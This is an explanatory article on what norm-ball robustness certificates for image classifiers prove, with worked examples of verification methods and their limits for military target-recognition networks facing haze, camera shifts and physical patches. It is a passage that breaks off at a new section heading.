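# What norm-ball robustness certificates mean against camouflage, weather and physical adversarial patches

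## Target recognition networks and the idea of a robustness certificate

Officials who review new weapons want recognition software whose behaviour they can predict, and a mathematical proof sounds like the strongest possible evidence of that. A robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network's output stays the same for every image in a stated set around a given image, such as all images whose pixels differ from the original by less than the eye can see. Researchers developed certificates mostly on handwritten digits and photographs of everyday objects. A target-recognition network, which classifies or locates military objects in sensor images, has to work on vehicles under snow, behind trees or beneath paint chosen to fool it.

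Goussac and Liivoja write in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) that a reviewer must be able to foresee a weapon's effects in normal or expected use, and that AI makes this difficult because its workings are opaque and its performance can degrade when conditions differ from the training data. In Defense One's *The AI arms race will be won on mathematical proof* (2025), former White House cyber officials Anjana Rajan and Jonathan Ring argued that testing cannot solve this problem but proof can, because it covers all conditions, "even the ones not yet imagined". Robustness certificates do not prove anything that broad, as their definitions show.

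### From image to label

Suppose a drone photographs a tank from above, and software crops and shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue. Cameras commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1. The tank image is then a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers in a fixed order. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and treat it as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, so they can measure the distance between two images.

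An image size of 224 by 224 pixels is realistic. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested networks on 18 types of military vehicle, including the T-72 and Leopard 2 tanks, and several of those networks take images of that size.

A classifier is a function that turns this list of numbers into a short list of scores, one for each class. Its output is the class with the highest score. If the classes are tank, truck and civilian car, and the tank image produces scores of 4.1, 2.3 and −0.6, the output is "tank". The classifier computes the scores in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights and adds the results, and every layer but the last then sets negative sums to zero. Training adjusts the weights until the correct class scores highest on labelled examples.

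An object detector must also locate objects, so it outputs rectangles, called bounding boxes, with class probabilities attached. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran eight families of detector on military footage and counted a detection as correct when its box sufficiently overlapped a human-drawn one. In one image, the human's box included the vehicle's gun barrel and the detector's did not, which lowered the overlap even though the detector had clearly found the vehicle. Before anyone can certify that a detector's output "stays the same", someone must therefore decide how far a box may move, whereas the condition is simple for a classifier. Partly for this reason, most work on certificates concerns classifiers.

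### Adversarial examples

A network can classify an image of a tank correctly and fail on a second image that looks identical. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could alter a network's prediction at will by making an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image. They called the changed images adversarial examples.

The change has to be non-random because it relies on many tiny nudges that all push the score the same way, so their effects add up. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate how each of the 150,528 values affects the score for "tank", nudge every value slightly in whichever direction lowers that score, and repeat. Ordinary camera noise raises some values and lowers others, so its effects largely cancel. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) likewise observes that small adversarial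 changes take little computation to find but rarely turn up by chance. The same kind of attack can displace a detector's boxes or make them collapse.

Engineers have proposed many defences, such as adding adversarial examples to the training data. According to Brau and colleagues, a defence often holds against the known attacks and then weakens when somebody writes a better one. Certificates are an attempt to end this cycle, since a proof that no change of a given size can succeed also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

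### Measuring the size of a change

Three definitions of the size of a change are widely used. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L0 is the number of values that changed, regardless of how much.

Take a grey image of only three pixels, with the values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80.

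| Change to the three values | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels shift slightly: +0.03, 0, −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2 |
| All pixels brighten slightly: +0.04, +0.04, +0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 3 |
| One pixel brightens a lot: 0, +0.30, 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |

The single bright spot is the largest change by L-infinity and by L2, and the smallest by L0.

A norm ball is the set of all images within a chosen distance, the radius, of a given image. Under the L-infinity norm with a radius of 0.05, the ball around the three-pixel image contains every image whose first value is between 0.45 and 0.55, second between 0.15 and 0.25, and third between 0.75 and 0.85. Drawn in three dimensions, this is a cube, and the L2 ball of the same radius is a round ball that just fits inside it. An L0 ball of radius 1 contains every image that differs from the original in at most one value, by any amount.

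In an image of realistic size, different norms can give very different values for the same change. Changing every value in the tank image by 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit camera can record, produces a change with an L-infinity norm of about 0.004 and an L2 norm of about 1.5. A proof that covers all changes of L2 norm up to 1 therefore does not cover this barely visible change, although it does cover turning one value from fully dark to fully bright. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) conclude more generally in *Position* that an attacker may be able to get round a certificate in one norm by working in another.

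Researchers settled on small norm balls because people do not notice a small enough change. But the norm of a change was always a rough measure of how noticeable it is. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which uses all three norms, acknowledges that no distance metric perfectly measures what looks similar to a human.

### Certificates and verifiers

The perturbation set is the exact set of changed images over which a certificate holds. It may be a norm ball. It may equally be every rotation of the tank image by up to five degrees, or every image that results from covering one small square with anything at all. For a classifier F, an image x and a perturbation set S, a certificate is a proof of the statement

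for every image x′ in S, F(x′) = F(x).

Testing the images one at a time cannot establish this. If each value in the tank image can stay the same or move one step up or down, the set contains about 3 to the power 150,528 images, a number with nearly 72,000 digits. A proof has to cover the whole set at once, usually by bounding how much the scores can change.

The program that searches for the proof is called a verifier. It can return a proof or a counterexample, which is an image in the set that the network classifies differently. The definition in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) also includes an inconclusive result. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it settles every claim given enough time.

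An unsound verifier can issue a false assurance, whereas an incomplete one merely withholds a true one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never certifies anything is sound. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) calls such a certifier vacuous. Completeness is harder to achieve because the verification problem is NP-complete for the common types of network, as *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) explains, and the running time of every known complete method can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Practitioners therefore use incomplete verifiers for large networks. When one of these fails to certify the tank image, the failure alone does not show whether an adversarial example exists or the verifier's bounds were simply too loose. Probabilistic methods accept a small chance of a false certificate, such as 0.1%.

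Even a sound verifier proves its theorem about a mathematical description of the network, which usually assumes exact arithmetic, while real computers round. Murray searched for false certificates caused by this rounding, using a certifier whose own correctness had been formally proved. The search found some, but on three normally trained networks they appeared only at radii below about two millionths. A search at the radii researchers normally use found none.

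Murray got a different result after tampering with the weights of a network that reads handwritten digits. The network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of those the search found a nearby image that the running network classified differently. This looks like a minor worry if the supplier is honest, but it is more serious if someone hostile has had access to the weights.

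### Clean accuracy and certified accuracy

Developers report results on labelled test images. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies for a stated perturbation set.

Suppose that a network labels 88 of 100 test images correctly. The verifier certifies 65 images, of which 60 are among the 88, so certified accuracy is 60%. The other five certificates are valid but do not count, because the network labels those images incorrectly. An attack program then finds adversarial examples for 20 of the 88, leaving eight that are neither certified nor successfully attacked. The true share of images that are both correctly labeled and robust is therefore between 60%, the certified accuracy, and 68%, the accuracy under attack.

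Certified accuracy has to be reported with its perturbation set, because 60% at an L-infinity radius of 1/255 is a far weaker result than 60% at 8/255. It also can never exceed clean accuracy, which is not always high for military images. Liezenga and colleagues tested detectors trained only on civilian data, using footage that included T-62 and T-72 tanks. For small objects seen from the air, no model reached 10% on average precision, a detection score that drops with missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes. A certificate for such a detector would mostly prove that its errors persist under perturbation. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military images is still necessary.

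### Stable, correct, and relevant to the field

A robustness certificate shows only that a recognition network's answer is stable within a specified set of perturbations. It does not show that the answer is correct or that the set contains the images the system will encounter in the field.

Brau and colleagues point out that if the network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees only that it remains confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. If the network labels the tank image "truck" and the verifier succeeds, this proves that the network labels every image in the set "truck". Cullen and colleagues, one of whom works for Australia's defence science organisation, give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class with the same confidence for every possible input, which would receive a certificate everywhere despite being useless. They add that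 an image an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, and they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other precautions.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certification in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, but their argument is compatible with most of the points above. They regard robustness inside a norm ball as a minimal requirement for using a network where security matters. That seems right, since a network that fails under invisible changes gives little reason for confidence under visible ones. Meeting this requirement, however, does not show that the network will withstand visible changes.

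Certificates also have different limits on the test bench and in the field. On the bench, people know the correct label of every image, so they can tell a certified right answer from a certified wrong one. But the proofs cover only those images, and *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that verifying the balls around chosen inputs gives no guarantee for unchecked balls. In the field, some methods can certify a new image in about the time it takes to classify it, but nobody has the correct label to check whether the certified answer is right.

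Mangal and colleagues report a standing complaint that the norm ball, as a perturbation set, is both too strong and too weak a model of an attacker. It lets the attacker set every pixel at will, but a tank crew has no access to the drone's memory. It also keeps each pixel within a few steps of its original value, a limit that a crew with paint, netting and branches has no reason to obey.

Rajan and Ring's account of proof raises the same difficulty. They write that a proof starts by defining the rules and assumptions, and their leading example is a quadcopter whose flight software withstood expert hackers after researchers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had applied mathematical proof to it. Engineers can write down what flight software is supposed to do, but nobody has written down which lists of 150,528 numbers show a tank. The perturbation set is used in place of that definition,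 so the proof does not cover conditions outside the set, whether or not anyone anticipated them.

Good results on one set of images can carry over poorly to another, as vehicle tests by van Woerden and colleagues show. They took a network trained on internet images and retrained only its final layer, with 16 images of each vehicle. Accuracy on unaltered test images rose from 55.6% to 88.0%. They then covered the test images with simulated snow, made of grey dots one to three pixels wide, in steps from no cover to complete cover. Averaged over all those steps, accuracy was about 30% before the retraining and about 32% after it.

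## How a norm-ball certificate is proved and what it states

To certify an image, a verifier has to show that the winning class keeps the highest score throughout the norm ball. It does this by proving that the margin, which is the winning class's score minus a rival's, stays above zero for every rival everywhere in the ball. Every image in the ball then gets the same label.

On large networks, verifiers usually compute only a lower bound, a number that the margin provably never falls below. A positive bound completes the proof, but a negative one is inconclusive. Interval bounds, linear relaxation and Lipschitz bounds are all ways to compute such a number. Randomized smoothing instead replaces the network's single answer with a vote over many noisy copies of the image.

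### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to check by hand:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

margin = h1 − 0.5 × h2 + 0.1

ReLU sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For the inputs (0.6, 0.2), h1 is 0.4 and h2 is 0.3, so the margin is 0.4 − 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.35.

If each input can move by up to 0.1 (an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1), then x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. So h1 lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and h2 between 0.1 and 0.5. The margin is lowest when h1 is as small and h2 as large as possible, so it is at least 0.2 − 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.05. The answer is certified because this lower bound is above zero.

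At radius 0.15, the same arithmetic gives h1 of at least 0.1 and h2 of at most 0.6. The bound is now 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.1, so certification fails. But the true minimum over this ball is 0.05, so the answer is robust. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest h1, which requires x1 to be 0.45, with the largest h2, which requires x1 to be 0.75. These can't occur together, but interval arithmetic keeps only the range of each neuron and ignores that both depend on the same input.

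In a deep network this loss recurs at every layer, so interval bounds on an ordinarily trained network soon become too wide to prove anything. The method's advantage is that it is simple. Cullen and colleagues note that it typically needs only one pass through the network, although it can use a lot of memory.

### Linear relaxation with branch and bound

Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by carrying a formula in the inputs through the network in place of a bare range. At radius 0.15 neither sum in the example can go below zero, so ReLU changes nothing and the margin simplifies to

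0.5 × x1 − 1.5 × x2 + 0.35.

This is smallest at x1 = 0.45 and x2 = 0.35, where it equals 0.05. The verifier has found the true minimum, and the answer is certified.

The method becomes approximate when a sum can be either negative or positive, because the graph of ReLU bends at zero. The verifier encloses the graph between straight lines. At radius 0.172, for example, x1 + x2 − 0.5 ranges from −0.044 to 0.644. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, so it overestimates h2 between them. Where h2 is 0.3, the line gives 0.322. Because a larger h2 lowers the margin, the overestimate lowers the bound to −0.005, while the true minimum is 0.006.

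Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem at the bend. Where x1 + x2 is at least 0.5, h2 equals x1 + x2 − 0.5 exactly, and the margin is at least 0.006. Where x1 + x2 is less than 0.5, h2 is zero and the margin is at least 0.156. Every point in the ball falls into one of these cases, so the margin is positive throughout the ball and the answer is certified.

| Radius | Interval bound | Linear relaxation | With one split | True minimum |
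|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | not needed | 0.15 |
| 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.05 | not needed | 0.05 |
| 0.172 | −0.166 | −0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Each uncertain neuron can double the number of cases, so twenty can produce about a million. A good verifier discards most of them early by choosing which neuron to split and tightening the linear bounds as it goes, but in the worst case the number of cases still grows exponentially with the number of uncertain neurons.

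Splitting is worth the extra computation on difficult images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which 13 verifiers attempted the same problems under time limits. One set had 200 problems on small colour photographs, chosen so that basic linear relaxation alone could not prove them. A deliberately simple entrant that used relaxation without splitting proved none of them. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, proved 127.

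### Lipschitz bounds

If a function has Lipschitz constant K, moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most K × d. If that function is a classifier's margin and its value at an input is m, no change shorter than m / K can reduce the margin to zero. The certified radius is therefore m / K.

In the two-neuron network, the first layer stretches the L2 length of any change by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, and ReLU never stretches it further. The output layer stretches it by at most about 1.12. Multiplying the two gives K ≈ 1.58, and the certified L2 radius is 0.35 / 1.58 ≈ 0.22. This radius happens to be exact, since the point (0.53, 0.41) lies at that distance and has zero margin.

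Mangal and colleagues explain that the Lipschitz constant K for a deep network is usually a product of the constants for its layers, so any slack in one layer multiplies the slack in the next. Engineers therefore design and train networks to keep the product tight. The method excludes some popular designs, because the standard attention layers in transformer networks have no Lipschitz constant. But it is very fast, because K is calculated once in advance and certifying a new image then takes little more than a division.

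### Randomized smoothing

Unlike the methods above, which analyse the network's weights, randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a "smoothed" classifier from any existing one. They make many copies of an image, add random Gaussian noise to each, and run the original classifier on every copy. The smoothed classifier outputs the label that the original returns most often.

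Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and pA the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label. If all the remaining probability might belong to a single rival, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an L2 radius of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and R is about 1.16.

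The formula comes from a geometric argument. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and when an attacker shifts the image, the cloud shifts with it. Among all classifiers that label 99% of the original cloud "tank", the one most favourable to the attacker has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's shift, with the mislabelled 1% beyond it. That boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. The attacker has to move the image that far before half the copies cross the boundary and "tank" loses its majority. Because this radius holds for the worst possible classifier, it holds for the real one, whatever its design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from the class probabilities alone.

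The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by using 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner, then another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. To certify a radius of 1.16, the network has to label about 99.1% of the copies "tank", slightly more than the pA that radius requires, to allow for a lucky sample. The chance that a misleading sample produces too large a radius is at most 0.1%. Larger radii require many more copies. Even if every noisy copy receives the same label, certifying a radius of four standard deviations takes roughly 100,000 copies.

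A smoothing certificate also covers only the vote over noisy copies of the image. If a drone saves time by running the underlying network once on the clean image, the certificate does not apply to its answer. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a single graphics card to certify one full-size photograph, while a plain prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds.

### How much current methods can certify

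The standard test is CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. TinyImageNet has 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks they describe as state of the art, checked by α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images each. The best certified accuracy at each L-infinity radius was as follows.

| Test images | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
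|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

Training for the larger radius greatly reduces accuracy, even on unaltered images. A network trained for 8/255 mislabels more than 40% of clean photographs, although there are only ten possible labels.

Some of the certified figures may understate the networks' robustness because the verifier ran out of time on some images. A second network for 2/255, wider than the one in the table, had a clean accuracy of 85.37% and a certified accuracy of 60.28%. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds without an answer on 14.33% of the test images, so the true share that the network classifies correctly and robustly could be anywhere from 60.28% to about 74.6%. The wider network may well be more robust than the one in the table, but nobody has been able to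 prove it.

ImageNet has full-size photographs in 1,000 classes and is closer to what a target-recognition network has to handle. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of its test images at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. These results date from 2019 and don't reflect the current state of the field. Mangal and colleagues reported in 2023 that Lipschitz methods had since been extended to ImageNet too. Cohen's figures also cannot be compared with the CIFAR-10 figures, because the norms differ. The largest L-infinity ball inside an L2 ball of radius 0.5 around an image of 150,528 values has a radius of only about 0.3/255.

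The competition does include one network of that size, with 138 million weights and the same 224 by 224 input as the tank image. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties the organisers set for it. Some properties covered changes to a single pixel and others covered changes to every pixel, but results on 18 selected properties do not give a certified accuracy.

Results on road signs were much worse. The 45 problems used three compact networks, two of which recognised German signs with more than 95% accuracy, and radii from 1 to 15 brightness steps out of 255. No verifier proved any of them, and α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for 36. The networks may not be typical, because they use weights of only +1 and −1 to save power. Still, the results show that high accuracy on clean images can reveal little about robustness, even to small changes.

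For object detectors, the competition counted the output as unchanged if the detector still produced at least one box for the same object with sufficient confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 such problems, using 52×52-pixel images and a much reduced version of the YOLOv2 detector. Such a proof does not rule out additional detections of objects that do not exist.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 returned at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which did so once. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on small transformer networks, where α,β-CROWN managed 123. This could be a real advance, or some of the proofs could be wrong. ACT returned ten incorrect results elsewhere in the contest, and the transformer problems may fail to expose unsound verifiers, according to their designers, because they had removed most of the images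 with known adversarial examples.

α,β-CROWN also won the previous year's contest, described by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, is a newcomer that two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, and it recorded no incorrect results. Neither contest compares these tools with Lipschitz methods or smoothing, and Cullen and colleagues complain that buyers have no common basis for choosing among the approaches.

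### What exactly is claimed

The first row of the table means that, for 6,604 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, one particular network returns the correct label both for the original image and for every version of it in which each of the 3,072 values has changed by at most 2/255.

A certificate applies to one set of weights, so if a supplier retrains the network, even slightly, it no longer applies until somebody runs the verifier again. It also covers only the numbers that enter the network after software has cropped and resized the picture. If that software shifts the crop one pixel to the left, many values may change by far more than 2/255, and the new image lies outside the ball. Rounding on the deployed computer can also matter, since the organisers of VNN-COMP found in 2025 that some counterexamples worked on one type of hardware but not on another.

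A supplier who calls a network "certified robust" should therefore state the norm, the radius, the test images and the method, and, if the method was smoothing, the chance of error.

### Certification in training, on a test set and in use

Mangal and colleagues point out that people use the word "certified" for activities at different stages of a network's life.

Certified training computes bounds on the margin while the network is learning and adjusts the weights to raise them. The networks in the table were trained this way, using interval bounds. This makes crude bounds far more useful, because training steers the network towards weights for which the bounds are tight. The training itself proves nothing, so the finished network still has to go through a verifier.

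Certifying a finished network on a test set gives its certified accuracy. This happens once, before deployment, so it can be slow. Mangal and colleagues doubt that it achieves much for networks that were not trained with certification in mind. They cite an earlier contest in which verifiers needed as much as five minutes per problem to settle up to 80% of the problems on one small network.

Certification at inference checks each new image while the system is in use. The system returns its label if the check succeeds, and otherwise abstains or calls for a human. Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing, linear relaxation and exact solvers too slow for this, which leaves Lipschitz bounds.

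The check works without access to the original image. Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε. Distance is the same in both directions, so the original lies within ε of the altered version that the system receives. If the check shows that the label is constant within ε of the altered version, the original must have the same label, so the attack has not changed it. The attacker can still make the check fail, and Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary can exploit this to make a system less useful. A system that abstains may be good enough for an opponent who only wants to avoid recognition.

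### From certified accuracy to accuracy under attack

A certificate covers one ball, but a buyer wants to know how the network will perform on images that nobody has tested. Mangal and colleagues supply the missing step with a theorem. Let D be the distribution from which unaltered images come, and let an attacker change each image by any amount up to ε, by any method. Then

accuracy under attack ≥ certified accuracy on D.

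If the network labels an image correctly and a sound verifier has certified that image, the certificate guarantees that the network's label stays the same after the attacker's change. By assumption, the correct label also stays the same, so the network is still right. Certified accuracy is the share of images that are both correctly labelled and certified, so accuracy under attack cannot be lower than certified accuracy.

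The theorem assumes that any two possible images with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart, and that no change of size ε alters the correct label. Mangal and colleagues call this mild and cite evidence for it from standard photograph collections, though it can fail for military images in which a decoy or a faint target differs little from something else. The theorem also assumes that the attacker stays within the limit ε and that the images in use come from the same distribution D as the tested ones. It therefore gives no guarantee in snow for a network tested in summer, even without an attacker.

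A test set only estimates certified accuracy on D, so the measured figure also has sampling error. Mangal and colleagues refer to Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over random samples is likely to be from the true value. With 10,000 randomly drawn images, the true certified accuracy is at most about 1.5 percentage points below the measured one, with 99% confidence. For the network measured at 66.04%, that means at least about 64.5%. With only 100 images, the margin grows to about 15 points, which matters for military equipment that few people have photographed.

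Mangal and colleagues add that, in principle, robustness need not reduce accuracy. They cite a result by co-author Klas Leino that if the classes are far enough apart, there is a function that is accurate, robust and easy to certify with a Lipschitz bound. They concede that such a function may be hard to learn, and the accuracies in the table suggest that researchers are still far from learning one.

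### What "guaranteed" suggests to users

Cullen and colleagues argue that people who hear "certified" or "guaranteed" will believe something stronger than the theorem, though they do not dispute the mathematics. They argue that the certified radius is only a distance within which the label does not change, although researchers often describe it as the distance within which no adversarial example exists. If an attacker has already turned a tank into a "truck", the certificate may measure how far the image is from becoming a "tank" again. They conclude that only the absence of a certificate is a reliable signal.

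This is compatible with the inference check of Mangal and colleagues, under which a certified image cannot be a successful attack, because the two results rest on different assumptions. The check works if every attacker stays within ε, and Cullen and colleagues accept that the label is then safe. Without that limit, an attacker can push an image well past the decision boundary, to a point where the wrong label is stable and will be certified. The remaining disagreement is about whether a user has any reason to believe that attackers will stay within ε. A network administrator might, for instance if software rejects files that differ too much from a reference copy, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for a camera pointed at an enemy vehicle.

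Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker. An attacker who can read the certified radius can start searching for adversarial examples just outside it. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This restriction may be difficult to enforce for a weapon that an opponent might capture.

Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but they still worry that people will drop precautions, and they call the likely result "security theater". Another objection is that certificates are still research tools for specialists who understand their limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that managers and officials will also make decisions based on the term "certificate".

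Two years earlier, Mangal and colleagues had offered a more fundamental defence. Nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person", so a proof needs a simpler, mathematically tractable set, such as the norm ball. A second network trained to judge similarity would not solve the problem, because an attacker could fool both networks at once. They add that norm robustness has sometimes brought robustness to other kinds of change, but they present this as an experimental finding that the certificate does not cover.

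This is a good reason for researchers to study norm balls, but a buyer who accepts it can still ask the supplier to replace "guaranteed" with the actual norm and radius.

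## How large field changes are when measured in pixels

Once a supplier has stated the norm and radius, a buyer can compare them with field conditions. The limits used here are an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the largest in the earlier table of certified accuracies, and L2 radii from 0.5 to 3, the range given earlier for full-size photographs. On the scale from 0 to 1, 8/255 is about 0.031. The tank image again has 150,528 values.

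### Ordinary changes to the tank image

Suppose the sun comes out and every value rises by 0.1. The picture looks somewhat brighter, and the tank is as easy to recognise as before. The L-infinity norm of this change is 0.1, or 25.5/255, more than three times the limit. Its L2 norm is

√(150,528 × 0.1²) ≈ 388 × 0.1 = 38.8,

about 13 times the largest L2 radius. To fit within an L2 radius of 3, the brightening would have to stay below 3/388, which is about two steps out of 255.

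Haze mixes the light from the scene with light scattered by the air. A common formula for it is

I′ = t × I + A × (1 − t),

where I is the original value, I′ the hazy value, t the fraction of the scene's light that gets through and A the brightness of the haze. In thin haze with t = 0.9 and A = 0.8, a dark pixel with the value 0.1 becomes 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17. It has changed by 0.07, or about 18/255. A mid-grey pixel of 0.5 changes by only 0.03, which is just under 8/255. But a single dark pixel among the tank's tracks is enough to put the whole picture outside the ball. To keep that pixel inside, the haze could block at most about 4.5% of the light.

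A small camera movement has a larger effect. Suppose the hull has a value of 0.2, the sand behind it has a value of 0.7, and the picture shifts sideways by one pixel. Values along the edge then change by 0.5, or 127.5/255. If the edge is vertical and runs the full height of the image, the shift changes 224 × 3 = 672 values, and the L2 norm of the change is 0.5 × √672 ≈ 13. An L2 radius of 3 covers only 12 pixels of such an edge.

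Finally, suppose someone fixes a printed patch to the turret, and the patch covers 2% of the image. That is about 1,004 pixels, or a square 32 pixels wide, with 3,011 colour values. If each value changes by 0.5, the L2 norm of the change is 0.5 × √3,011 ≈ 27.

| Change to the tank image | L-infinity norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| *Limits for comparison* | *8/255* | *0.5 to 3* |
| Faint camera noise, standard deviation 1/255 | about 4.5/255 | 1.5 |
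| Thin haze, half the values at 0.1 and half at 0.5 | 17.9/255 | 20.9 |
| Brightening by 0.1 | 25.5/255 | 38.8 |
| One-pixel shift across a full-height edge | 127.5/255 | 13.0 |
| Patch on 2% of the pixels | 127.5/255 | 27.4 |

Only the faint noise fits within any of these limits, and even that is too large for an L2 radius of 0.5. The limits describe changes that people can hardly see. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) altered a full-size photograph at several L2 distances, each time making it as different as possible by a standard measure of visual similarity. Below a distance of 5, there was almost no perceptible change.

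### Unproven does not mean wrong

A certificate gives no information about images outside its ball, and the network may still classify them correctly. The table therefore does not show that a network will fail in haze or sunshine. Ford and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network, with no certificate, on CIFAR-10 photographs altered in software. Averaged over five levels of severity, it correctly classified 94.0% of the brightened images and 90.4% of the foggy ones.

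Even for changes inside the ball, a failed proof does not necessarily mean that the network is vulnerable. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared ways of training networks for robustness. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on adversarial examples still classified 72.41% of test images correctly under strong attacks at a radius of 2/255. Yet the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each. The network was probably robust on many of them, but its weights made this hard to prove.

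For a change outside the ball, then, a buyer has to rely on tests or on a different kind of certificate.

### Why a larger ball does not help

Enlarging the ball until it contains the brighter tank requires an L-infinity radius of 0.1. The brightened versions of the tank image lie along a single line, since one number determines the whole picture, but the ball lets all 150,528 values vary independently. At each corner of the ball, every value has moved up or down by exactly 0.1. Two of the corners are the brighter and darker tanks. The number of other corners has more than 45,000 digits, and nearly all of them show the tank under coloured static that no working camera would record.

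The verifier also has to cover changes that vary from pixel to pixel, and some of these are far more harmful than uniform brightening. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, raising both inputs from (0.6, 0.2) by the same amount b leaves their difference unchanged and gives a margin of 0.35 − b, so the answer survives any brightening of less than 0.35. If the inputs can move separately, the first can fall while the second rises, and the margin reaches zero at a radius of only 0.175. No sound verifier can therefore certify the ball of radius 0.3, although the network withstands every brightening of that size.

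Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, describe the same problem for changes of viewpoint. A large enough ball might contain the view from a new camera position, they write, but it would also contain so many other images that the bounds would be too loose to prove anything.

Better verifiers cannot remove this obstacle. The L-infinity radius has to be 0.5 to include the one-pixel shift across the tank's edge, and a uniformly grey image, with every value at 0.5, lies within that distance of every possible image. If a verifier certified one picture as "tank" and another as "truck" at this radius, the network would have to give the grey image both labels. A sound verifier can therefore issue certificates at this radius for only one class.

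The loss of accuracy is already severe well below that point. Mao and colleagues' best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64% at a radius of 2/255 and 35% at 8/255. The brighter tank requires a radius three times as large as 8/255.

Certification over large norm balls does work for handwritten digits. Mao and colleagues certified 93.95% of test digits at a radius of 0.3. Digits are almost pure black and white, and Ford and colleagues explain that a network can exploit this by treating every value below some threshold as black. Thresholding did not make their own adversarially trained network robust in general. When random specks covered parts of the digits, it classified 27.5% of them correctly, against 81.4% for an ordinary network. Thresholding also depends on a clear gap between dark and light values, which a green vehicle in the shade of a tree doesn't have.

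Distance is also a poor guide to whether a change matters. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) show four altered versions of a photograph of a rose hip, all at an L-infinity distance of 240/255 from the original. The fruit is still recognisable after noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, but the fourth change turns the picture into something else. They then applied 150 combinations of corruption and severity to 5,000 photographs and compared the resulting distances with those between photographs of different classes. Any L-infinity limit small enough to exclude images of another class also excluded many harmless corruptions.

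Their alternative measures how far a change moves an image towards known examples of other classes. A score of 1 means the image has moved halfway to one of them. Even strong blur and noise score low, so a set of changes defined by a limit on the score can include them. Severe weather still scores high, because it removes much of the information in the picture. Muthukumar and colleagues used the measure to run attacks, which is useful for testing but does not prove robustness.

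### Attackers who have no reason to stay inside

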